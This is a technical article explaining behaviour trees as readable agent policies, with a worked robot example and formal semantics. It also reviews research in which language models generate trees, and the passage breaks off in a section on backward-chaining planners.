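# Behaviour trees written by language models as readable, editable agent policies

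## What a behaviour tree is and how it serves as a policy

A behaviour tree is a small program, drawn as a tree, that decides many times a second which of an agent's skills should run. The agent may be a robot arm, a drone or a video game character, and its skills are ready-made abilities such as grasping a cup or driving to a charger. For most of the method's history, people wrote these trees by hand. Language models can now write them from an instruction in plain English. This is appealing because a person can follow the tree's logic and change it before the agent acts, which is far harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

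An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, call it "the mapping from state to action", where the state includes everything that affects the choice, such as the battery's charge, the arm's position and whether a loaf is on the table. Every agent has a policy, even if its designers never wrote it down in a readable form. A behaviour tree is a way to write a policy down and to build a large policy from smaller ones. In one of Ögren and Sprague's examples, a self-driving car might have separate policies for parking, overtaking and keeping its lane, and it needs a way to choose between them.

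Behaviour trees come from video games. Studios had been using finite state machines, in which a character is always in one state, such as patrolling or attacking, and each state has rules for switching to others. Those rules became hard to manage as characters gained abilities. According to Ögren and Sprague, games had this problem first because walking and picking things up are trivial in a virtual world but research problems in a real one, so game programmers had many skills to coordinate years before roboticists did. They credit the important early steps to Michael Mateas, Andrew Stern and Halo developer Damian Isla. Robotics papers followed around 2012, including Petter Ögren's *Increasing Modularity of UAV Control Systems*, on drones. The game engines Unreal and Unity both have dedicated tools for behaviour trees, according to the robotics site Robohub. Roboticists mostly use the trees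 through two software libraries, BehaviorTree.CPP for C++ and py_trees for Python.

"Behaviour tree" is also the name of a different notation, used in systems engineering. Geoff Dromey devised it in the early 2000s to turn the written requirements for a large system into diagrams that analysts can search for gaps and contradictions. The literature on that notation is no help with robot policies.

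### Ticks, return values and nodes

Execution starts at the root, which sends out a signal called a tick at regular intervals. Many games tick each tree every other frame or five times a second to spread the computing load, according to Game AI Pro's *The Behavior Tree Starter Kit*. The tick travels down the branches, and every node it reaches returns success, failure or running to its parent. Running means the node has started something but not finished it.

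The end nodes, or leaves, come in two kinds. A condition tests something and answers at once, so it never returns running. An action runs a skill, which may take minutes. The inner nodes decide which leaf gets the tick, and two of them do most of the work. A sequence ticks its children from left to right for as long as they succeed. A fallback, which many authors call a selector, ticks its children from left to right for as long as they fail. Colledanchise and Ögren (2014), in *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems*, set the rules out much like this:

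| Node | Success | Failure | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | all children succeed | one child fails | one child returns running |
| Fallback | one child succeeds | all children fail | one child returns running |
| Condition | the test is true | the test is false | never |
| Action | the skill finishes | the skill cannot finish | the skill is under way |

A sequence stops at the first child that returns failure or running, and a fallback stops at the first that returns success or running. Neither ticks the children to the right of that child, so children further left have higher priority. Colledanchise and Ögren give the example of a drone whose root is a sequence with two children, "Guarantee altitude above 1000 ft" and "Perform Mission". Whatever the mission is, it runs only while the altitude subtree returns success.

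*Behavior Trees in Action* (2020), a study of robotics applications, lists two further kinds of inner node. A decorator has one child and changes that child's return value; an inverter, for instance, swaps success and failure. A parallel node ticks all its children and returns once a chosen subset has succeeded. Despite its name, a parallel node in py_trees ticks its children one after another and only then applies the designer's rule for what to return, as *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) points out.

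### A robot that fetches bread

Suppose a household robot has to put bread on the table without letting its battery run out. In the tree below, condition names end with a question mark and action names end with an exclamation mark.

```
Sequence
├─ Fallback
│  ├─ BatteryAtLeast20%?
│  └─ Charge!
└─ Fallback
   ├─ BreadOnTable?
   └─ Sequence
      ├─ Fallback
      │  ├─ HoldingBread?
      │  └─ PickFromPantry!
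      └─ PlaceOnTable!
```

Each fallback starts with a condition, followed by something that would make the condition true. Ögren and Sprague recommend this pattern and name such subtrees "Make sure X". If X already holds, the subtree succeeds at once without the robot doing anything to achieve X.

The table shows the tree over five ticks. A dash marks a leaf that gets no tick. On a real robot, hundreds of uneventful ticks would separate each row from the next.

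| Tick | Battery | Bread | BatteryAtLeast20%? | Charge! | BreadOnTable? | HoldingBread? | PickFromPantry! | PlaceOnTable! | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | in pantry | success | – | failure | failure | running | – | running |
| 2 | 21% | in gripper | success | – | failure | success | – | running | running |
| 3 | 19% | in gripper | failure | running | – | – | – | – | running |
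| 4 | 20% | in gripper | success | – | failure | success | – | running | running |
| 5 | 20% | on table | success | – | success | – | – | – | success |

At tick 1, the root sequence ticks the battery fallback. Its condition succeeds, so Charge! gets no tick and the root moves on to the bread subtree. The bread is neither on the table nor in the gripper, so the tick reaches PickFromPantry!. That action returns running, and every node above it returns the same value. By tick 2, the gripper is holding the loaf, so HoldingBread? succeeds and PlaceOnTable! gets the tick instead.

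At tick 3 the battery has dropped below 20%, so BatteryAtLeast20%? fails and the fallback ticks Charge!, which returns running. Because this first child hasn't succeeded, the root sequence doesn't tick the bread branch, and the robot stops placing the loaf. The tree needs no separate rule for a low battery during placing, because the battery fallback comes first in the sequence. A low battery would interrupt picking in the same way. The robot also drives to the charger still holding the loaf, because no leaf puts it down.

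At tick 4 the robot resumes delivering the loaf, although the tree stores no record of the unfinished job. The conditions lead back to PlaceOnTable! because the loaf is still in the gripper. If someone had taken the loaf while the robot was charging, HoldingBread? would have failed and the robot would have gone to the pantry for another. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) describes the same effect in a tree for delivering an item, where another controller takes over at the next time step if the robot loses the item while placing it.

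Tick 4 also shows a flaw in the tree. The robot stops charging at 20%, as soon as the condition succeeds again, so the example works only if the charger is close to the table. If it were at the far end of the house, the battery would drop back to 19% within a few metres and the robot would go back and forth, perhaps indefinitely. Control engineers call this chattering, and Colledanchise and Ögren flag it as a concern for any controller that switches between behaviours. A badly chosen order of conditions can also cause it. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) shows a tree that checks whether the robot is at the delivery point before checking whether it holds the cube. The robot drives to the delivery point, leaves to fetch the cube, fails the first check because it has left, and turns back, repeatedly.

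### The formal definition

Colledanchise and Ögren gave the trees a definition in the language of control theory. It treats every subtree, from a single leaf to the whole tree, as the same kind of object. Their 2014 version had three parts: a function for the system's next state, a function for the return value, and a time step. Ögren and Sprague's later version is a pair,

$$\mathcal{T}_i = (u_i, r_i),$$

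in which both members are functions of the state $x$. The controller $u_i(x)$ gives the command that subtree $i$ issues, and $r_i(x)$ gives its return value: running, success or failure. One function covers what to do and the other what to return. Write $S_i$ for the set of states in which subtree $i$ returns success, $F_i$ for those in which it returns failure and $R_i$ for those in which it returns running. A condition is then simply a subtree whose $R_i$ is empty.

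Two rules build larger trees. For $\mathcal{T}_0 = \text{Sequence}(\mathcal{T}_1, \mathcal{T}_2)$:

$$(u_0, r_0)(x) = \begin{cases} (u_2, r_2)(x) & \text{if } x \in S_1 \\ (u_1, r_1)(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For $\mathcal{T}_0 = \text{Fallback}(\mathcal{T}_1, \mathcal{T}_2)$:

$$(u_0, r_0)(x) = \begin{cases} (u_2, r_2)(x) & \text{if } x \in F_1 \\ (u_1, r_1)(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

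A sequence behaves like its second child wherever the first has succeeded, and like its first child everywhere else. A fallback does the same with failure in place of success. A sequence therefore succeeds on $S_1 \cap S_2$ and fails on $F_1 \cup (S_1 \cap F_2)$, while a fallback succeeds on $S_1 \cup (F_1 \cap S_2)$ and fails on $F_1 \cap F_2$. Nodes with three or more children are built by nesting, so $\text{Sequence}(\mathcal{T}_1, \mathcal{T}_2, \mathcal{T}_3)$ is $\text{Sequence}(\mathcal{T}_1, \text{Sequence}(\mathcal{T}_2, \mathcal{T}_3))$.

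In tick 3 the battery is at 19%, so the state lies in the failure set of BatteryAtLeast20%? and the battery fallback takes both its functions from Charge!. The fallback therefore returns running, which puts the state outside its success set. As a result, the root sequence takes both its functions from the fallback, and the motors receive the command from Charge!.

Doing this for every state turns the tree back into a mapping from state to action. The three conditions allow eight combinations, and they collapse into four cases (on the assumption that an action returns running whenever it gets a tick):

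| Battery at least 20%? | Bread on table? | Holding bread? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | Charge! |
| yes | yes | either | nothing; the root returns success |
| yes | no | no | PickFromPantry! |
| yes | no | yes | PlaceOnTable! |

Ögren and Sprague call the set of states in which a node has control its operating region. They prove for behaviour trees in general that the leaves' operating regions never overlap and together cover all the states in which the root returns running. A behaviour tree is therefore a policy in the sense that it assigns exactly one leaf to each of those states.

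The definition of a behaviour tree doesn't specify what happens after the root returns success or failure. If the pantry is empty, PickFromPantry! fails, the failure passes up through all four inner nodes above it, and the tree has no other action to try. Ögren and Sprague leave the next step to the user, who might shut the robot down or add another layer on top.

### Memory, and the tree as XML

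These formulas describe nodes without memory, whose children start afresh from the left at every tick. Most libraries also have nodes with memory, which resume at the child they had reached and skip the earlier ones. The difference matters a good deal when a language model writes the tree, because the model's output is text and the names in that text differ from one library to the next. In the XML format of BehaviorTree.CPP, the bread tree looks like this:

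```xml
<root BTCPP_format="4" main_tree_to_execute="FetchBread">
  <BehaviorTree ID="FetchBread">
    <ReactiveSequence>
      <ReactiveFallback>
        <BatteryAtLeast20/>
        <Charge/>
      </ReactiveFallback>
      <ReactiveFallback>
        <BreadOnTable/>
        <ReactiveSequence>
          <ReactiveFallback>
            <HoldingBread/>
            <PickFromPantry/>
          </ReactiveFallback>
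          <PlaceOnTable/>
        </ReactiveSequence>
      </ReactiveFallback>
    </ReactiveSequence>
  </BehaviorTree>
</root>
```

The leaf names lose their punctuation because XML does not allow it in tags. The opening line states the format version and names the tree that runs on startup, following the header in AutoAPMS's *XML Format*, the documentation of a tree editor. The library's parser prints a warning and continues if the version is missing, according to its source code on the documentation site of the Robot Operating System (ROS). A parser described in py_trees' *Ports (Experimental)* can also build a py_trees tree from the same file.

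The outermost node needs to be a `ReactiveSequence` because a plain `Sequence` in this library has memory. Once a child returns running, a plain `Sequence` does not tick the earlier children again, according to Faconti (2025), in *sequence_node.h File Reference*. If the outermost node were a plain `Sequence`, the root would resume at the bread branch on tick 3 without ticking the battery condition. The robot would carry on at 19%, then 10%, until it either delivered the loaf or ran out of power in the hallway. A reader who knew the textbook rule for a sequence but not how this library implements it would miss that.

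Memory is useful elsewhere in the same tree. If only the battery fallback has memory, then once Charge! has started, the fallback returns to it at each tick without checking the 20% condition. The robot stops chattering because it charges until Charge! reports success, presumably at a full battery.

In the reference pages for version 3 of the library, Colledanchise and Faconti (2023) warn that a `ReactiveSequence` should have no more than one asynchronous child, meaning one that can take longer than a tick. The bread tree breaks this rule twice, since both charging and fetching can return running under the root, and both picking and placing can under the inner sequence. Anyone running it should check how their version handles one running child displacing another. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotic Applications* (2024) reports that behaviour trees have no reference semantics,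 that execution differs between libraries and even between versions of one library, and that the meaning of halting a subtree depends on the implementation. This last difference affects the bread tree because PlaceOnTable! has to be halted at tick 3, while the loaf is in mid-air.

A tree can also store information in a blackboard, a set of variables that all its nodes share. Serbinowska and colleagues give the example of a tree whose blackboard holds a number. Each tick halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, so starting from 6, two ticks give 3 and then 10. For the bread robot, a variable for "charging in progress" would stop the chattering just as effectively as a node with memory. Either approach makes the tree harder to read, because the same scene in the kitchen can lead to different actions depending on what earlier ticks stored. The state in "mapping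 from state to action" therefore has to include the tree's own stored values.

### Other ways of writing a policy

The shortest policy for the bread robot is a fixed list of steps, picking up the bread and then placing it on the table. It needs no conditions and works as long as nothing goes wrong. Control engineers call this open-loop control because the robot carries out the commands regardless of what happens in the meantime. Iovino and colleagues argue that such lists lead to faulty behaviour in factories where robots share space with people, who move things.

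A decision tree runs a series of tests on the state of the world and ends at an action, and the four-row table above is effectively one. According to Iovino and colleagues, behaviour trees differ mainly in having the running value, which allows an action to last longer than a tick. The failure value is another difference. If a grasp with the left arm fails, a fallback can try the right arm, whereas a plain decision tree has no way to return the result of an action.

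Finite state machines are the main alternative to behaviour trees, and industry still prefers them. As a state machine, the bread robot would have four states: charging, picking, placing and done. To respond to any event at any time, the machine needs a transition from each state to every other, which makes twelve. A fifth state brings the total to twenty. Colledanchise and Ögren compare these transitions to the GOTO command of early programming languages, which jumps to another line without recording where it came from. They compare a behaviour tree to function calls, which return to the caller. A subtree only has to return its status, and needs no information about its neighbours. Iovino and colleagues built both kinds of controller from the same robot skills for a pick-and-place task. The robot behaved the same with either controller, but the tree became easier to maintain than the state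 machine as the task grew.

According to Robohub, behaviour trees are easy to compose and modify, but some alternatives make it easier to design reactive behaviour such as switching between modes. Robotics papers, however, praise the trees for being reactive. The two views probably concern different things. A tree without memory reacts well to anything its conditions can currently detect, but "stay in night mode until somebody cancels it" depends on a past event. A tree needs a blackboard variable to store that event, whereas a state machine stores it by being in a state.

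Such variables close the gap in what the two can express. Serbinowska and colleagues prove that a tree with a finite blackboard is equivalent to a finite state machine, and that a tree whose blackboard can hold integers of any size can compute whatever a Turing machine can, and so whatever any computer program can. The choice between a tree and free-form code is therefore about how the policy is written. A dozen lines of Python with nested if-statements inside a loop could also drive the bread robot. But a script can contain anything, so a reader has to work out the structure of each new one, while a tree joins its parts in a handful of ways and gives every part the same interface. That regularity also suits model checking, an exhaustive automatic search for runs that break a stated rule. It doesn't extend inside the leaves, because actions such as PickFromPantry! still run ordinary code.

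A neural network policy is the least like any of these. It computes the action from the state using a great many learned numbers, none of which has to correspond to a condition such as "the battery is low". It can also handle tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as closing a gripper around a soft loaf. Behaviour trees and neural networks can be combined. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees* (2018) notes that learned controllers can be efficient but seldom come with guarantees. It places one inside a hand-designed tree in a way that preserves the original design's guarantees, with an inverted pendulum as the example. An engineer can read such a tree to see when the network has control, but the network's own choices remain as hard to read as before.

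## Language models that write the whole tree

Robots load behaviour trees from text files, so a language model can write a tree much as it writes code. In the most direct method, the model decides the entire structure, including which conditions to test, which inner nodes to use and how to order the children. In other systems, a planning algorithm builds the structure and the model does less.

For the bread robot, an engineer would first list the robot's conditions and skills, such as HoldingBread? and PickFromPantry!, with a short description of each. (Some coding agents query the robot for this list themselves.) A program then puts the list into a prompt with the instruction, the rules of the XML format and perhaps an example tree. The generating model outputs a tree as text. Another program validates the tree by checking that the text parses and that every leaf is on the list. If the tree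 passes, the robot's software links each leaf to the skill of the same name and starts ticking the tree. If it fails, the program usually prompts the model to try again.

Suppose the instruction is "Put bread on the table and don't let the battery run out". It doesn't specify that the battery fallback has to come first, or that the root has to be a `ReactiveSequence`. The model has to infer both from the prompt and any trees and code in its training data. If it uses a plain `Sequence` as the root, the tree still passes validation, but the robot may run out of power.

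### Prompting with an example

In *Robot Behavior-Tree-Based Task Generation with Large Language Models*, Cao and Lee (2023) made what they believe was the first attempt to apply large language models to behaviour trees. They described an existing tree to the model as a list of phases and steps, in which each phase stands for a sequence under the root and each step for an action. One example was fitting a wheel to a car, with steps such as "Pick the wheel" and "Align wheel with wheel hub". The prompt then named a new task, "Desktop assembly", and left its procedure blank. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, filled in four phases with 11 steps, and ChatGPT filled in three phases with eight steps. Because the reply has the same pattern as the example, a program can turn it directly into a tree. Another program chose the example by picking the closest match from a library of four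 trees.

The example strongly influenced the result. For 30 tasks, Cao and Lee divided the number of actions in each tree's smallest phase by the number in its largest, so a flat list of steps scores 0 and an evenly divided tree scores 1. The average was 0.12 when they simply asked text-davinci-003 for a behaviour tree and 0.65 when they gave it the wheel example, close to the example's own 0.67. The example also affected the level of detail. ChatGPT's assembly plans averaged 3.2 steps that joined two parts when the example had one such step, and 5.7 when the example had five.

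These plans were in ordinary English, which a robot can't execute. Cao and Lee therefore compared the verb in each step with seven that stood for the robot's abilities: pick, drop, push, pull, rotate, move and place. If none was close enough in meaning, the program asked the model to break the step down further. "Install" was not close enough, but "connect" and "secure" were, although none of the seven seems to cover securing a processor with screws. When ChatGPT was told to break down "Install CPU" using only those seven verbs, it used others, including "locate" and "align". Cao and Lee did not run any of the trees on a robot.

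Ao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Tree Generation using Large Language Models for Sequential Manipulation Planning*, did work with a real robot, an arm that assembles a set of gears and changes grippers as it goes. They gave GPT-4 the next assembly step, the current state of the workbench and a description of the robot's actions. They then compared four ways of getting a tree out of it, on 17 tasks:

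| Method | How it works | Trees that could run | Trees that reached the goal | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | the model writes the tree in one go | 17 | 12 | 49 s |
| Iterative | a simulator's results go back to the model | 17 | 12 | 49 s |
| Human in the loop | the model follows a list of actions, then a person comments | 17 | 16 | 85 s |
| Recursive | the model works backwards from the goal | 13 | 13 | 231 s |

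The simulator made no difference because every tree in the first two rows could already run. The failures were logical errors, mostly in trees that were too shallow or lacked well-defined actions. A person's comments seem to have fixed most of these, but that method also gave the model a list of actions to follow, which may explain some of the improvement.

In the recursive method, GPT-4 plans how to reach a goal, keeps only the last action of the plan and turns that action's preconditions into new goals. For example, to insert a gear onto a shaft, the arm has to hold the right gripper and the gripper has to hold the gear, and each of those may need its own actions. All 17 trees produced this way had their actions in a logical order, but four broke the format and couldn't run. The method also used about ten times as much text as the one-step method. LLM-as-BT-Planner (2025), a later paper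 from the same group, also has four prompting strategies, including one with a person in the loop.

Stronger models have long since replaced GPT-3 and GPT-4, so these success rates are out of date. But most of the later systems still include an example in the prompt or test the effect of adding one.

### Fine-tuning small models

Large models usually run on their makers' servers, so a robot without a reliable connection can't depend on them. The alternative is to fine-tune a model small enough to run on the robot. Fine-tuning here means training the model further on pairs of instructions and trees, and it is difficult to get enough pairs.

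Artem Lykov and Dzmitry Tsetserukou introduced LLM-BRAIn in 2023. They fine-tuned Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters, on about 8,500 training pairs that another language model, text-davinci-003, had produced. To test LLM-BRAIn, they showed people two trees and asked which one it had written. *BTGenBot* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2024) objected that mistakes in text-davinci-003's trees would pass into the new model, and that the test didn't measure whether the trees worked.

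BTGenBot instead used about 600 trees that people had written for open-source robotics projects and tested on robots. GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each tree, and the researchers checked about ten of these by eye. They fine-tuned three seven-billion-parameter models from Meta's Llama family. Without an example in the prompt, none of the models' trees passed the validator on any of nine tasks. With an example, the best model passed four tasks, and seven after a clean-up program deleted unknown actions and surplus parameters. GPT-4o passed seven without the clean-up. Some of the deleted actions were the model's attempts to express an instruction such as "skip a place you can't reach". Deleting them happened to fix the tree, but the program would also delete an unknown action that the task needed. The validator only worked for tasks with a known solution.

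Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a different source of training trees in *A Study on Training and Developing Large Language Models*. They generate the trees with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a plan by sampling many possible continuations and concentrating on the promising ones, and then check the results automatically.

*BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026), which replaces BTGenBot, has only one billion parameters. The researchers started with the same collection of human-written trees that they had used for BTGenBot and kept the 570 that parsed correctly. They asked GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, for three variants of each, with a new structure but the same leaves. After cleaning, 1,413 variants remained, and a second round that started from these added 3,791. GPT-4o mini then wrote a task description and a list of the available actions for each of the 5,204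 trees. That total is the sum of the two generated sets, so the human-written originals appear to be excluded. Two years earlier, the same researchers had criticised LLM-BRAIn for training on trees written by a model. They now do the same, although each of their trees descends from one that people had tested on a robot.

The list of actions matters because it was missing from the first BTGenBot's training data, and that model often used actions the robot didn't have. Fine-tuning the new model, a version of Llama 3.2, took about 30 hours on two graphics cards. The system has two ways to catch errors:

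- Before the run, a parser checks the XML and compares every leaf with a file of permitted actions. If anything is wrong, the model writes a new tree.
- During the run, a logger records where a leaf failed and what was on the blackboard. If a fallback or a retry in the tree deals with the failure, nothing else happens. Otherwise the model rewrites that subtree, the parser checks it, and the robot carries on with the new version.

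The second of these is a problem for anyone who wants to approve a tree in advance, because the robot may finish the job with a subtree that no person has seen.

Izzo and colleagues also built a benchmark of 52 simulated tasks, 32 in navigation and 20 in handling objects on a table. They designed the 16 hard tasks to be unlike the trees that the training data came from. The table gives the number of tasks on which each model's tree ran and reached the goal:

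| Model | Easy (18) | Medium (18) | Hard (16) | All 52 | All 52, with one example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTGenBot-2 with error recovery | 18 | 17 | 12 | 47 | 51 |
| BTGenBot-2 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 44 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with error recovery | 18 | 15 | 7 | 40 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 17 | 15 | 5 | 37 | 44 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 15 | 14 | 5 | 34 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17 | 13 | 4 | 34 | 44 |
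| BTGenBot (2024) | 13 | 10 | 7 | 30 | 37 |

The success rates in the paper's abstract, 90.38% and 98.07%, come from the top row and so include error recovery. Without error recovery, the model succeeded on 85% of tasks, or 92% when given an example. It took 5 to 11 seconds to write each tree on an old consumer graphics card, while GPT-5 Thinking took 34 to 40 seconds.

The small model did impressively well for its size, particularly on the hard tasks, but part of its lead comes from familiarity with the format. With one example in the prompt, GPT-5 Thinking succeeded on seven more tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on ten more. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. The tests on physical robots, a wheeled vehicle and a small arm, covered only the 18 easy tasks. The small model succeeded on 17 of them, and on all 18 with error recovery.

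With error recovery and no example in the prompt, all 52 trees passed validation, meaning they were well formed and used only permitted actions, but five failed in simulation. Three human experts also judged whether each tree's structure and logic matched the task, and by majority vote they approved 49. At least two trees therefore passed both validation and expert review but failed in simulation.

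### Writing code and parsing it into a tree

Language models are trained on far more Python than behaviour-tree XML, so *Code-BT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a restricted kind of Python, which an ordinary program then converts into a tree. The method needs no fine-tuning.

In the first phase, the model reads the task and picks the functions it needs from a library. Each function is either a condition or an action, and the library holds only names and descriptions. In the second phase, the model writes code that combines them, one subtask at a time. The code may use only `if`, `else`, `not` and `return`, every result has to be true or false, and each block can have only one outermost if-else. Slightly abbreviated, part of the bread tree would look like this:

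```python
def get_bread():
    if not holding_bread():
        return pick_from_pantry()
    else:
        return True

def deliver_bread():
    if get_bread():
        return place_on_table()
    else:
        return False
```

In the third phase, a parser turns each pattern into a node. The first function acts only if its condition is false, so it becomes a fallback with HoldingBread? and PickFromPantry! as its children. The second function continues only if its first step succeeded, so it becomes a sequence with the first function as a subtree.

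This conversion is easy to check because the same code always gives the same tree. But the code has no equivalent of a behaviour tree's "running" status. A Python programmer would expect the program to call `holding_bread()` once, before the robot sets off for the pantry. The finished tree may test it again during the trip, depending on whether the converter writes nodes with or without memory, which nobody can tell from the code.

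Before the conversion, a program checks that the reply is in the right format, that the Python is valid and that it follows the rules. If not, the model gets a description of the problem and tries again, and most tasks need no more than three rounds. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 24 household tasks from a robotics benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K. They compared it with six variations on asking the model to reason step by step, some of which wrote the tree directly and some of which wrote code first and had the model convert it:

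| Generating model | Code-BT | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 87.50% | 70.83% |
| GPT-4o | 83.33% | 66.67% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.17% | 50.00% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.67% | 50.00% |

They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the feedback, the pass rate fell by about 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 50 for GPT-4o. When the language model did the conversion instead of the parser, the pass rate fell by about 42 points for DeepSeek and 29 for GPT-4o. Making the model write all the code in one go lowered the pass rate by about 23 points for both. So most of the benefit comes from the conventional software around the model, which rejects bad code and does the conversion reliably.

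The pass rates are less reliable than BTGenBot-2's because a language model simulated each tree in text, with no robot or physics simulator running it. The model labelled each outcome as good, badly reasoned or unreachable. DeepSeek also gave every tree a mark out of 100 for qualities such as logic and robustness, but the marks differed little between methods. Among the trees that DeepSeek generated, Code-BT's passed most often but got the second-lowest average mark of the seven methods.

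### From a camera image to a tree

The systems described so far receive only text. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues, 2026) adds a photo of the table. The model also receives the instruction, the list of skills, some safety rules and a name for every object, while separate software tracks where the objects are. The model returns a tree in JSON, another text format. The skills are unusually small, such as closing the gripper or moving it to a position, so the tree must specify details like approaching an object from above.

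Adami and colleagues fine-tuned Pixtral, an open model with 12 billion parameters, without using any real photos. For the training examples, a physics simulator produced 10,000 scenes of coloured blocks and cylinders, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote an instruction and then a tree for each scene. A script checked every tree's format and object names and found two mistakes in the whole set. People checked the logic of only a random sample.

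On 20 new requests similar to the training tasks, but with real photos, every tree from the fine-tuned model worked. The trees also ran on two different makes of robot arm. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash produced no usable trees until the prompt included an example. GPT-5 then succeeded 80% of the time and Gemini every time. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model therefore matches the model that wrote its training data, and it can run on local hardware. A tree can pass a format check and still fail. One version of the model, trained with a slightly different objective, always replied in valid JSON, but none of its replies worked because they all contained fields that the robot's software didn't accept.

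The photo's contribution is less clear. In one test, the model had to stack "the L-shaped objects", a shape that wasn't in its training data, and it chose the right ones. But the object names in the prompt included `left_green_l_1` and `top_green_l_0`, which would help a model even without the photo.

The model also failed in ways that the training tasks help to explain. When asked to swap two cylinders, it picked up the green one and tried to place it where the yellow one still stood, without first putting either aside. This was much like the stacking tasks it had trained on. When Adami and colleagues replaced the gripper with a suction cup in the list of skills, the model used the new skill names correctly but switched on the suction at the start, before the arm had touched anything.

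In a third test, Adami and colleagues asked the model to put a black object on a white one in a scene that had neither. The model wrote a well-formed tree that referred to `black_cylinder_0` and `white_cube_1`. They argue that this is safe because the first condition, which checks whether the gripper has reached the black cylinder, would fail and stop the tree. But in their trees the same kind of condition also fails before every normal movement, since the gripper hasn't arrived yet, so its failure can't be enough to stop the arm. What happens next depends on how the movement skill handles an object without a position. Checking the names in the tree against the list of real objects would catch the mistake before the run, and their script already did this for the training data.

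### Do models compose trees or recall them?

A model that writes a good tree for laying a table may be combining rules in a new way or adapting a tree it has seen. Everyday tasks can't show which, because the training data is full of them. In *ORDER*, Sathi and Tiwari (2026) avoid this problem by inventing a world with physical laws that no model can have seen before. These laws determine the safe order in which to move ordinary cubes, discs and cylinders. Red objects, for instance, are subject to a "Rubescent Decay Field".

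The main score is the share of object pairs that come in the right order:

$$\tau_{\text{order}} = \frac{C}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the right order and $D$ the number in the wrong order. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. A tree that breaks the format gets 0.

GPT-4.1, with no access to the laws, wrote valid trees for 96.3% of 82 new scenes and included a guard wherever one object stood on another. But its score was 0.480, or 0.498 without the invalid trees, almost exactly what guessing would give. No model could be expected to do well without knowing the laws, but worryingly, these trees had the same tidy structure as correct ones. When GPT-4.1 could look up the relevant laws, its score rose to 0.606, although the number of scenes with a completely correct order fell from 22 to 10.

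Sathi and Tiwari then trained three open models of four to eight billion parameters on a long description of the invented world. One version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.55 to 0.81 at putting objects in order in scenes it had never seen. But only 4.9% of its replies were valid when they asked it for a tree. Models with this kind of training tended to write an analysis in prose instead. A second round of training, on 424 pairs of instructions and trees, fixed the format and brought the tree score to 0.848, the best in the study.

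Sathi and Tiwari take this as evidence that the model learned the laws and composes trees from them. Two of their other results make that doubtful. The same Llama model scored 0.830 with the second round of training alone, without reading the laws, so the 424 sample trees must contain most of what the test requires. Another version had practically memorised the description and scored only 0.54 on ordering unseen scenes, yet its trees tied for first place at 0.848. Learning the laws does seem to help on a stricter measure, the number of scenes with every object in the right place, which was 36 of 82 after the second round alone and 49 after both. Even so, the best-scoring model got the order wrong somewhere in about two-fifths of its trees. Sathi and Tiwari also acknowledge a weakness in the correct answers, which GPT-4.1 produced after being given the laws.

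The test scenes were new, so these models certainly weren't copying whole trees. But the trees all follow much the same pattern, moving one object after another, with a fallback where something is in the way. ORDER therefore supports the view that a small model can fit a familiar pattern to an unfamiliar scene. It doesn't show whether the model can come up with a new pattern. The swap that Adami and colleagues tried tests that more directly, and their model reverted to stacking.

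### What a reviewer receives

In one of the ORDER scenes, a blue disc lies on top of a brown cube, with a grey cylinder and a blue cube nearby. The generated tree was valid but had two mistakes. It moved the grey cylinder first instead of third, and it moved the disc in a separate step instead of inside the fallback that clears the way to the cube. An operator typed in the correct order and structure, and the model then rewrote the tree correctly. The operator had to know the laws of the invented world to catch the first mistake, while the second is visible to anyone who knows how these trees should look.

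A reviewer of any tree from these systems likewise gets a complete tree that is ready to run. A program has confirmed that it parses and, in most of the systems, that it uses only skills the robot has. No algorithm has checked whether the tree reaches the goal, or whether the conditions for each action will hold when the tick gets there. Stricter control of the format doesn't help with this. When Sathi and Tiwari forced a fine-tuned model to follow the XML grammar at every step of generation, the trees still compiled, but their content got worse.

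## Language models that share the work with a planner or search algorithm

When a language model writes a whole tree, nothing guarantees that the tree will reach the goal. Planning algorithms can provide that guarantee, and roboticists used them to build behaviour trees before large language models existed. But a planner can't interpret a request like "put some bread on the table", so several systems combine the two. The language model turns the request into a goal, written as conditions that the robot can test, and the planner builds a tree that makes those conditions true. In a looser arrangement, the model proposes trees or changes to them, and a search algorithm looks for the best result.

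### Backward chaining

Backward chaining starts from the goal and works back to something the robot can do now. Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren (2016), in *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees*, showed how to build a behaviour tree this way. An engineer first describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and its effects. For the bread robot, the descriptions might be:

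| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge! | none | BatteryAtLeast20% | nothing |
| PickFromPantry! | none | HoldingBread | nothing |
| PlaceOnTable! | HoldingBread | BreadOnTable | HoldingBread |

The planner puts the goal conditions in a sequence and ticks it:

```
Sequence
├─ BatteryAtLeast20%?
└─ BreadOnTable?
```

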